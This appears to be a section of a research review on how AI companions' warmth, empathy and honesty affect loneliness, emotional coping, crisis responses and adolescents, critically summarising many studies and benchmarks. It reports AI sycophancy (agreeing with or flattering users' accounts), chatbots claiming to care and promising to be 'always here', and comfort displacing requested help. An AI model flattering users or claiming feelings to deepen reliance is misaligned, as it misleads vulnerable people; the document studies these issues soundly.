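
An agent's manner seems to affect how people feel right after talking to it. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested several versions of a chatbot in 15-minute conversations. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a deliberately useless version had no effect on loneliness, and a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it a little. A helpful version that was also empathetic, friendly and upbeat reduced it most, by about as much as a conversation with another person. Much of the benefit may come from feeling heard.

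The researchers also ran a week-long experiment with about 1,100 people, some of whom talked to a companion every day. In the companion group, reported loneliness fell by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, according to De Freitas's account in To Vima.

Those effects are large, but they may not last. Answers to a question about loneliness right after a pleasant chat partly reflect mood. Standard loneliness questionnaires cover things like feeling left out or lacking companionship, which an enjoyable 15 minutes is less likely to change.

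*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* found different effects on mood and loneliness among 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, another texted a randomly chosen first-year student, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). But loneliness fell by only about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, compared with about 9% among students who texted each other (The Star, *Lonely?*, 2026).

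Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain its poor result. Ruo-Ning Li, the study's lead author, suggests that people also need to give something back, which they can't do with a chatbot. A simpler possible explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. The students paired with another person were the most likely to keep texting after the study ended. The result shows that a new acquaintance helps a new university student more than a chatbot does, but it is weaker evidence about someone who has no acquaintance available.

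### Several weeks of daily use

Longer experiments mostly compare using AI with not using it, or with using it less. They can't be used to identify which design feature caused an effect, because the agent's voice, warmth, memory and tendency to agree are all present at once.

In the largest such experiment, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, had more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365 and adds that the AI group spent less time with friends and family.

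With about 6,000 people in each group, an experiment can detect an average difference of roughly 0.05 standard deviations, so even small changes can be statistically clear. The pattern is more persuasive than any single result would be, because loneliness and eating alone in the evening moved in the same direction, and eating alone is a fact rather than a feeling that people might misreport. The researchers had also registered their plan to measure both feelings and real-life contact, in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*.

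It is less clear that AI itself was the problem. The instruction made people discuss their personal lives every day, which many would not otherwise have done. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", and a daily diary might do the same. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics also ended up slightly worse off than people who debated policy, although both groups used AI. A third group that wrote about their lives without AI would have helped settle the question.

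Participants in the French experiment enjoyed their conversations even as their loneliness rose. Both can happen because a person can benefit from an AI companion and still lack human company. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 people who used conversational AI for social purposes. Those with closer bonds to their AI were much more likely to feel that it gave them care and belonging, but closeness was only weakly linked to how lonely they were in general.

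A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Word games are a better comparison than ordinary life because both groups had a daily task. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The trial makes a large effect of three weeks' use unlikely, but it can't rule out a small harm of the kind the French experiment could detect.

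Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like. Those who saw it that way reported that it influenced their dealings with other people more. This may mean that human-like design matters more for people who want more social connection. However, the researchers did not vary how human-like the chatbot was, and people who see a chatbot as human-like may be more willing to say that it influenced them.

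### Two weeks without AI

Studies that ask people to start using AI provide little evidence about those who already depend on it every day. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses, and the researchers checked for ChatGPT messages sent from any device.

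The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the study | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after it ended | −0.16 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 (not distinguishable from zero) |
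| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The fall in loneliness was small, and its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly. According to the paper's summary, abstaining increased time spent socialising, but the average difference was not statistically significant. The difference did widen day by day, as we would expect if people gradually found other ways to spend their time or get help.

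Few participants used ChatGPT as a friend. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people who gave up AI asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. If this explains the effect, an assistant can reduce human contact without a warm manner or an expressive voice, just by answering questions that people used to ask one another. Making such an assistant colder would then do little good, but having it suggest asking a colleague might help.

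That explanation doesn't cover everyone. When participants in the two-week group were asked how their social lives had changed, 42.3% of their answers reported little or no change, and only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. People who had spent more time on AI each day gained no more from the break than lighter users, but people who had held their accounts for longer did gain more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, but account age could also reflect other differences between early and late adopters.

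Participants knew which group they were in. Those who completed the two weeks earned an $80 bonus, while those who completed one day earned $5.71. The $80 bonus could have improved people's mood or made them want to report a success. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), though a reanalysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Everyone had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who would find it hardest.

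Two weeks after the break, the abstainers were still less lonely and reported a greater sense of competence and autonomy. They also said they were using AI less than the other group, but the usage data that some of them shared showed no significant difference. One possible explanation is that they had kept up contact with the people they turned to during the break. Another is that a successful fortnight without AI changed how they described themselves.

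### Following users for a year

None of these experiments lasted longer than about a month. To study longer periods, researchers have to follow people who choose their own level of use, so they face the same problem that the OpenAI and MIT trial had with its heavy users.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. The sample was more than 2,000, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026). *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for company, and that this use predicted later loneliness. Repeated surveys, unlike a single one, show which change came first, but they can't rule out a common cause. Moving to a new city, for example, could lead someone to start using a companion in March and to feel loneliest in June,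 even if the companion didn't make the loneliness worse.

An August 2026 paper by Yutong Zhang and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* found that the people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing. The link was strongest among those with the fewest people to talk to. Unhappy people have more to confide, and people without friends have fewer alternatives, so we would expect much the same pattern even if confiding in a companion did no harm. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) therefore goes too far in presenting the finding as a reversal of the usual rule that opening up to someone brings people closer.

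Many of the same researchers then studied change over time in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and confided in them more. At the follow-up, heavier users tended to spend less time with other people in person (a correlation-like coefficient of −0.14 to −0.17, depending on the measure), and people who spent less time with others tended to have lower wellbeing.

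The evidence is thin for the sequence in the paper's title, in which sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing "through" lower human interaction. Chatbot engagement at the start of the year had no significant direct link with wellbeing at the end. The two were linked only through engagement at the follow-up, which the researchers measured in the same survey as time with people and wellbeing. They can't tell from that survey whether chatbots had replaced friends or whether people who had lost friends had turned to chatbots. The estimated link through human contact was also very small, with wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower for someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot engagement.

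## What helps when a user is upset?

A reply that acknowledges a feeling usually comforts people, and readers often rate such replies from AI systems above those written by humans. But immediate comfort is a poor predictor of how well people cope weeks later. The best evidence of longer-term benefit comes from trials of chatbots that follow a structured technique, such as helping someone question a painful belief, though many of these trials compared the chatbot with little or no other support.

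Suppose a user writes, "They gave the promotion to someone I trained. I feel worthless." An agent can reply in at least six ways, and most replies combine several of them.

| Reply | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | "You taught this person the job, and now they've moved up ahead of you." | To show understanding and let the user correct a misreading |
| Validation | "Most people would feel hurt by that." | To make the feeling less shameful |
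| Reappraisal | "Your manager made one decision about one job. It doesn't measure your worth." | To change the interpretation behind the pain |
| Practical advice | "Ask your manager what would have made the difference." | To improve the situation itself |
| Question | "What has been the hardest part?" | To find out what the user wants |
| Referral | "Is there a friend you could ring tonight?" | To bring in people who can do what software can't |

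Reappraisal is probably the easiest approach to get wrong, because the user's interpretation may be correct. If a manager chose someone else because of the user's age, a kinder reading of the decision would be false.

### What AI systems write

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) divides supportive language into ten types, including all of the above except referral. It compares how three language models and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts. Almost every AI reply contained mirroring (97–100%), and nearly as many contained validation (90–96%) and advice (89–99%). Questions appeared in 11%, 6% and 1% of the three models' replies. The human writers asked questions more often, although neither they nor the models could receive an answer.

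The AI replies also followed a predictable order. About nine in ten alternated between mirroring and validation, then moved on to advice, information or more mirroring, compared with 61% of the human replies. Someone who gets this formula every evening may well tire of it, even if it may suit a single reading. That could be one reason the lift in mood from friendly versions faded in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which used one of the same models.

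Designers can change how an agent responds to an upset user by giving it a role. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 Reddit posts three times, once without instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The therapist version also offered more reappraisal and other new perspectives (up 0.22 standard deviations) and agreed slightly less with the user's account of events (down 0.10). The friend version agreed more (up 0.21) and offered slightly less reappraisal (down 0.08). An agent can therefore be more soothing without agreeing more, which matters because agreement easily extends to endorsing whatever the user did.

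The 94 US adults who rated the replies found the friend's and the therapist's about equally helpful, scoring them 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Even with a checklist, most of the adults missed 12 of the 30 instances of agreement that two clinically trained raters had both marked. Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot for agreement in particular. It may be more general, since the adults also missed a third of the reappraisal, and the trained raters often disagreed with each other about what counted as agreement. Either way, a company that only asks users whether a reply was helpful won't find out which kind of help its agent gives.

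### Feeling heard, and by whom

Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a review that pooled 19 comparisons of AI and human replies. Readers rated the AI replies as more empathic in all 19, by about half a standard deviation on average.

How much higher people rate AI replies than human ones depends on who wrote the human replies. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked people to imagine events such as going to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Participants then chose whether to read a reply from a person or an AI, with the source always labelled truthfully. When student research assistants had written the human replies, participants rated the AI's 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. When the human replies came from crisis responders and others whose answers had already scored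 well, the gap was about 0.2 points. Half the events in that study were happy ones, which may also have narrowed the gap. Despite these ratings, participants chose the human more often, in 57–62% of choices.

The same reply can feel different depending on who people think wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. People who believed a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings after reading it. Participants gave lower ratings if they even suspected that the human had used AI.

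Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a smaller penalty for labelling relationship advice as AI. The label made no clear difference in their first experiment, but 31% of participants couldn't recall what the researchers had told them about the author, so they may not have noticed the label. In the second experiment, which displayed the label on every page, advice labelled as AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower for quality. AI-written advice still scored about half a standard deviation higher than human-written advice, whichever label it carried.

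The two sets of results are compatible if labels matter more to someone who is upset than to a bystander. Rubin and colleagues' participants were reading about their own lives, while Festor and colleagues' participants were judging advice meant for someone else.

In ordinary use, people know that they are talking to software. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment that comes close to this situation. When replies were truthfully labeled, people felt equally heard by the AI and by a human. AI did better than the humans in the studies by Wenger and colleagues, but participants had chosen the source of each reply, and people who choose an AI presumably mind it less. The humans in all these comparisons were strangers. A friend who remembers the user's last disappointment might do much better, but might not be available.

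### When comfort replaces the help someone asked for

An empathic reply can fail to answer the user's question. Ariel and Laban (2026) call this goal displacement in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. They built a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, to measure it. In their example, a frightened user who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A good reply acknowledges the fear and then gives steps, such as claiming unemployment benefit that day and working out monthly spending. A reply that shows goal displacement tells the user to take time, lean on friends and remember that they aren't alone, but omits the steps or makes them hard to find.

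Ariel and Laban use a "deletion test" to check whether comfort accompanies the help in a reply or replaces it. Raters mentally cross out every sentence that only comforts or encourages, then judge what remains. They score the reply 0 or 1 if what remains is complete, 2 if it is noticeably thin, and 3 if almost nothing is left. Help counts as displaced if two raters' scores average at least 2.

The 230 scenarios vary in whether the user is distressed and whether some hard fact, such as an eligibility cutoff, rules out the obvious answer. Sixty-five have both, 65 have only the hard fact and 65 have neither. In the other 35, a distressed user wants only comfort, so the scoring is reversed and unrequested problem-solving counts as a failure. The researchers gave the scenarios to 18 models and scored 4,134 replies without knowing which model had written them. The table shows failure rates for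 half of the models.

| Model | Distress and a hard fact: comfort replaced help | Hard fact only: encouragement replaced help | Distress only: problem-solving replaced comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.3% | 52.3% | 5.7% |
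| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.5% | 6.2% | 25.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.0% | 6.2% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.8% | 21.5% | 34.3% |

The benchmark's headline score combines the first two columns, so it is a poor guide to how a model treats upset users. GPT-4o's headline score is 17.0%, but nearly all of that comes from users who weren't distressed. With distressed users, the leading models rarely offered comfort in place of help, but several older or smaller models that anyone can download often did. Ariel and Laban point out that companies increasingly deploy such models because they are cheap.

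Even some strong models still make the opposite mistake, and may give a to-do list to a person who only wants to vent. These rates are rough because they are based on 35 scenarios, so 5.7% is two replies.

Preference training seems to reduce displacement, though it can encourage flattery. OLMo-2 is an open model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. In scenarios with both distress and a hard fact, its displacement rate was 52.3% both before and after it was trained on example replies. The rate fell to 13.8% after preference training, which used pairs of better and worse replies. Other AI models scored the replies, and their displacement scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

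Displacement also differs in principle from sycophancy, since a reply can flatter a plan and still list every step. In a separate test, two people scored 80 replies for both faults. They found sycophancy in 28 replies and displacement in six, three of which were also sycophantic. Six cases are too few to establish that the faults are unrelated.

These rates don't measure how often everyday conversations go wrong, because Ariel and Laban wrote the scenarios and checked that each could cause at least one leading model to make the mistake. The benchmark also covers only the first reply, and a reply that passes may still contain bad advice.

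### Feeling better and coping better

Few studies directly test whether people who feel better after a chat cope better later. The trials that measured both suggest that the immediate improvement predicts little about later coping. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, participants briefly felt better but had no lasting gain in emotional health.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a problem with health, work or relationships or, in the control group, hobbies. Discussing a problem lowered well-being at first, but two to three weeks later the two groups did not differ in well-being.

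About 75% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, so people hadn't simply ignored it. In the hobby group, 60% said the same, which suggests that some of the advice was easy to take or that people are quick to say yes. The sample represented the general population, so many participants may have had little distress to relieve.

### Chatbots built around a technique

Therapeutic chatbots often ask people to do something harder than accept sympathy, such as reappraise what upset them. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot that spends about 20 minutes on reappraisal. It asks what happened, identifies a belief such as "I'm not good enough", examines the evidence for and against it, explores other explanations and helps the user put any change of view into words.

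The researchers worried that a model told to both validate and challenge the user would mostly validate, so they gave the model instructions for only one stage at a time. A second request to the same model checked progress, and the conversation couldn't move past the second stage until the user had voiced a limiting belief.

One trial randomly assigned 254 adults to a chatbot or to questionnaires alone. After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. About a month after the chat, the difference had shrunk to 0.26 because the control group had kept improving. Distress was then 9.8 points below its starting level in the chatbot group and 7.3 points below in the control group. The chat may therefore have sped up a recovery that would mostly have happened anyway.

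The control group's improvement is surprising, because participants' breakups had happened almost 18 months earlier on average. People sometimes report less distress merely because they are answering the same questions again. A third of participants missed the one-week questionnaire. The control group also had no conversation, so 20 minutes of attention might explain part of the effect.

Older therapeutic chatbots produced smaller benefits than that first-week result. One of them, Woebot, uses cognitive behavioural therapy techniques, which teach people to test unhelpful thoughts and change habits. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, reports that two weeks with Woebot reduced students' depression by about 0.44 standard deviations compared with reading information, but made no significant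 difference to anxiety.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 17 comparisons in adolescents and young adults and found that chatbots reduced depression by an average of 0.43 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.62). The results varied widely between trials. Chatbots that select from prewritten replies had the most reliable effect. Chatbots that generate their own replies may have a large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

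These figures don't show that a therapeutic chatbot works better than ChatGPT, because the comparison groups mostly had no general chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by assigning 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. But with about 60 people in each group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. That is larger than Woebot's advantage over reading information, so a pilot of this size can't settle whether the therapeutic structure adds any benefit.

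### Signs of crisis

Comfort and technique are not enough when a user shows warning signs such as talk of wanting to die, plans for suicide, or beliefs that have lost touch with reality. The agent then needs to put safety first and direct the person to human help. Some laws now require companion apps to have a procedure for this.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company retrained its default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. In one sample conversation, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new reply acknowledges the user's fear but rejects the belief, stating that no outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers a calming exercise and suggests contacting a professional, a trusted friend or a crisis line.

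The sample reply on emotional reliance is less convincing. A user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, and ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to human relationships, not replace them. But it also says "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me" and offers to be available at any time. Both statements are typical of the relational style that may have encouraged the user's preference.

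OpenAI estimated how common such conversations were and measured the new model's replies in three ways.

| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
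| Acceptable replies in automated tests, previous GPT-5 and new | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. Luettgau and colleagues give an estimate of 800 million users, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people.

Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 1,500 in every million users show signs of suicidal intent, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. For every million users, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to avoid missing real cases.

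The improvements are probably real, since clinicians and automated tests both found them, but their size is uncertain. OpenAI defined what counts as an undesired reply and doesn't give the starting rate in real use, so we can't tell how many bad replies remain. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of judgements, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had guessed between "desirable" and "undesirable". All the measures assess ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether the people who read them were safer.

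Long conversations are also a problem, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already listed them among the weaknesses of the company's safeguards. An ordinary-looking request can mean something different if the user spoke of suicide an hour or a week earlier. OpenAI's May update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern.

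In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, the update increased the share of safe replies by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. When the warning signs came from separate conversations, the gains were 39% and 52%. The company again gives no starting levels, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

### The risk of a cold reply

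Caution about warmth could go too far. Warm agents have drawbacks, including a loss of accuracy that is larger with sad users. But a person with nobody else to ask may stop writing after a curt answer, and then even excellent advice or a crisis number won't reach them.

People who turn to chatbots may be especially vulnerable. In *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction*, Trylińska-Tekielska, Fijałkowski and colleagues (2026) let 19 psychology students choose between a chatbot and a psychologist. Those who chose the chatbot were lonelier, and they described it as a safe place to express emotions without judgement. With so few students, this is weak evidence at best, and the study didn't test a colder chatbot for comparison.

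In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were no more likely to drop out with the cold versions of the agent than with the friendly ones. That counts against the idea that a reserved manner drives most people away. But the participants were paid to come back, and they weren't writing in the middle of a crisis.

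## How do these choices affect children and adolescents?

Adolescents who read two chatbot conversations felt closer to the chatbot that said it cared than to the one that said it had no feelings, and trusted it more. Researchers have not yet followed children for long enough to know whether years of talking to such a chatbot would change how they handle feelings or friendships. For younger children, much of the evidence comes from watching them play with talking toys, which often misheard them or responded badly when they mentioned a feeling.

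### How children learn about feelings

When a two-year-old's tower falls, the child may have no word for the feeling. A parent might say "That's so frustrating", offer a hug and suggest a wider base. *Parent and Peer Emotion Responsivity Styles* describes an influential account by Eisenberg and colleagues, in which parents teach children about emotions by showing their own, reacting to the child's and talking about feelings.

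*A Preliminary Evaluation of the Cultural Appropriateness*, a paper on a parenting programme, breaks what psychologists call "emotion coaching" into five steps. The parent notices the emotion, treats it as a chance to connect and teach, helps the child name it, validates it, and helps the child manage it or solve the problem while setting limits on behaviour. A chatbot can name and validate a feeling in one sentence, but it will often miss a feeling the child hasn't mentioned, and it can't take a wooden block from a child who is hitting someone with it.

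Preschoolers whose mothers name emotions while telling stories understand emotions better, according to research cited in *Thai and American mothers socialize preschoolers’ emotional development differently*. This is a correlation, and talkative families may differ in other ways. *Associations Between Fathers’ and Mothers’ Psychopathology Symptoms, Parental Emotion Socialization* describes the findings on parents' emotion talk as mixed. Emotion coaching as a whole has firmer support from a randomised trial reported in *The Tuning in to Kids parenting program delivered online improves emotion socialization*, where teaching parents these skills improved how they responded to emotions and how their children behaved.

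Children also learn from being misunderstood. For example, a baby may want to rest while the parent keeps tickling, until the parent notices or the baby adapts. Researchers call this recovery "repair", and they study it by asking a parent to play with a baby for two minutes, keep a blank face for two minutes, and then play again. *From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels* cites a study in which babies were most likely to become securely attached when misunderstandings happened but were repaired quickly. Insecure attachment was more likely when misunderstandings went unrepaired or rarely happened.

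Friends provide harder practice because they have no duty to be patient. *The influence of children’s emotional comprehension on peer conflict resolution strategies* defines peer conflict as opposition between people of equal power and notes that researchers consider it an essential developmental task. However, *Influence of Teachers’ Grouping Strategies on Children’s Peer Social Experiences* links conflict to loneliness, depression and dropping out of school, while friendship gives children a place to practise cooperating and negotiating. Children seem to benefit from getting through a quarrel with the friendship intact.

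### Would a patient agent remove practice or provide it?

A chatbot doesn't need an apology and is still available after an insult, so children who spend a lot of time with one may miss practice they need. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* argues that adolescents who rely exclusively on a chatbot for a long time may come to expect acceptance without conflict from everyone, and withdraw when real friends fall short. According to Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), Thao Ha and colleagues distinguish "relational displacement", in which an adolescent talks to AI instead of a person, from "maladaptive relational learning", in which the adolescent picks up unrealistic expectations of people.

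*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) suggests that teenagers learn from social reactions they don't expect. When a teenager makes a joke and gets silence instead of laughter, for example, the silence prompts them to rethink the joke or the audience. An agent that reacts warmly to everything rarely surprises them in this way, so they have less to learn from.

The rival prediction is that an agent lets people practise difficult conversations. Someone too nervous to tell a friend "You hurt me" can try several versions first without risking the friendship. Neugnot-Cerioli also takes this possibility seriously, especially for teenagers who struggle to find support elsewhere.

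Both predictions assume that practice matters. They differ on what time with an agent replaces and on whether practising with software makes the real conversation easier. The same agent could help one child and hold back another. For example, a 14-year-old who drafts an apology with a chatbot and then phones the friend has practised twice, while one who feels so much better after the chat that the call no longer seems necessary has practised less.

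It is also unclear which children would gain most. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes two older theories about online contact. The "social compensation" theory is that people with few relationships benefit more from it, and the "social enhancement" theory is that people who already have many relationships benefit more.

The research on babies looked at them and their caregivers, a very different situation from a teenager using an app. It therefore can't settle whether the first prediction is right, though it might seem to favour it because an endlessly agreeable agent creates few misunderstandings. Neugnot-Cerioli's synthesis doesn't settle the matter either. It draws on existing research, consultations with experts and companies, a two-day workshop and a policy discussion, and it acknowledges that evidence on the effects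 of AI lags behind adoption. Its contributors include Ha, as well as Pilyoung Kim, who led the experiment below, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

### A chatbot that cares and one that has no feelings

Kim and colleagues tested how adolescents react to the two manners. They recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read, in random order, the two conversations from the start of this report about a student whose group ignored their ideas. The relational chatbot tells the student, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The transparent one replies, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting".

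The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The chatbot's manner affected closeness about two and a half times as much as it affected trust. The study measured trust with a single question, from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust", so we can't tell whether adolescents thought the relational chatbot was more competent, more honest or both. The result for human-likeness is less surprising, because one chatbot had just said it was a machine.

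Among those who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% of adolescents preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. Parents were more cautious, at 53.4% and 28.8%. When people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot are included, about 60% of adolescents and half of parents preferred the relational one. Twenty-seven adolescents wanted neither. Many parents seem to find the relational style acceptable, which will matter to any company that hopes parents will choose the more reserved option.

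### Was the transparent chatbot equally helpful?

Kim and colleagues conclude from a statistically non-significant difference (p = 0.082) that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful. The means don't support this conclusion, because the difference in helpfulness is larger than the difference in trust, which they treat as real. If the chatbots are similarly helpful, a company could make a chatbot seem less human without making it less useful.

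A simple check is possible because each adolescent rated both chatbots. The test divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual differences divided by the square root of the number of people. The paper does not report that standard deviation, but it can't be larger than the standard deviations of the two ratings added together:

1.04 + 1.14 = 2.18

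With about 283 adolescents, the standard error is at most 2.18 ÷ √283, or 0.13, so the difference of 0.41 is at least 3.2 standard errors from zero (p < 0.002). The difference in trust is also significant by the same method.

The published p-value probably differs because the researchers' model included characteristics such as age. In some such models, the test estimates the difference for a child aged zero unless researchers first subtract the average age from each person's age. The model's result for human-likeness is also far weaker than a difference of 0.73 should produce, which suggests this kind of problem.

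The adolescents rated the transparent chatbot as less helpful, by a little more than a third of a standard deviation, but still well above the middle of the scale. They were judging someone else's conversation, so we don't know whether the transparent chatbot would actually have helped less.

### Which adolescents preferred the relational chatbot?

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have weaker relationships and more stress. Kim and colleagues used scales on which 50 is about average for the reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation. Parents' ratings of family relationships averaged 46.6 for adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot and 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent one. The adolescents' own ratings averaged 55.8 and 51.6, respectively, for stress, and 51.3 and 44.9 for anxiety.

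Participants who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker peer relationships than those who liked both chatbots equally, but not clearly weaker than those who preferred the transparent one. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly among the three groups.

The paper describes the adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot as socially and emotionally vulnerable, which seems too strong, since their anxiety was close to average. The unusual group was the adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot. They were notably calm, but there were only about 35 of them. The survey also can't show that a relational chatbot makes anyone anxious, because the adolescents had only just read the conversations. More likely, adolescents who want comfort prefer a chatbot that uses comforting words.

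Neugnot-Cerioli cites a UK survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help, 50% said so.

### What reading a conversation can't show

Because every adolescent rated both chatbots in random order, something in the conversations must have caused the differences in ratings. But the two manners differ in several ways, any of which could have been the cause. The relational chatbot also sounded excited, and the transparent one referred to research and to what "many students" feel.

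The student's lines differed too. In the relational version, the student thanks the chatbot halfway through, which suggests to the reader that the chat is helping. In the transparent version, the student is still worried late in the conversation about seeming annoying.

Kim and colleagues compared a warm chatbot that claims to care with a cooler, transparent one that admits it has no feelings. The transparent chatbot refers to itself as "AI", as if describing someone else, and it could have disclosed the same thing in a friendlier way. We therefore can't tell from their results how much closeness or helpfulness a warm chatbot would lose just by being honest. A more useful comparison would include a chatbot that is both warm and honest. Honesty probably has some effect of its own, because in earlier experiments they cite, children saw a robot as less human-like and trusted it less after it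 told them that it lacked human psychological capacities.

Reading a conversation is also a much weaker experience than taking part in one. A promise to be "always here" may seem sweet when read once, but comforting or tiresome by the thirtieth evening of talking to the agent. Adults who talked to a friendlier model for a month became more attached to it, but no comparable trial has tested adolescents.

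### Toys that misread feelings

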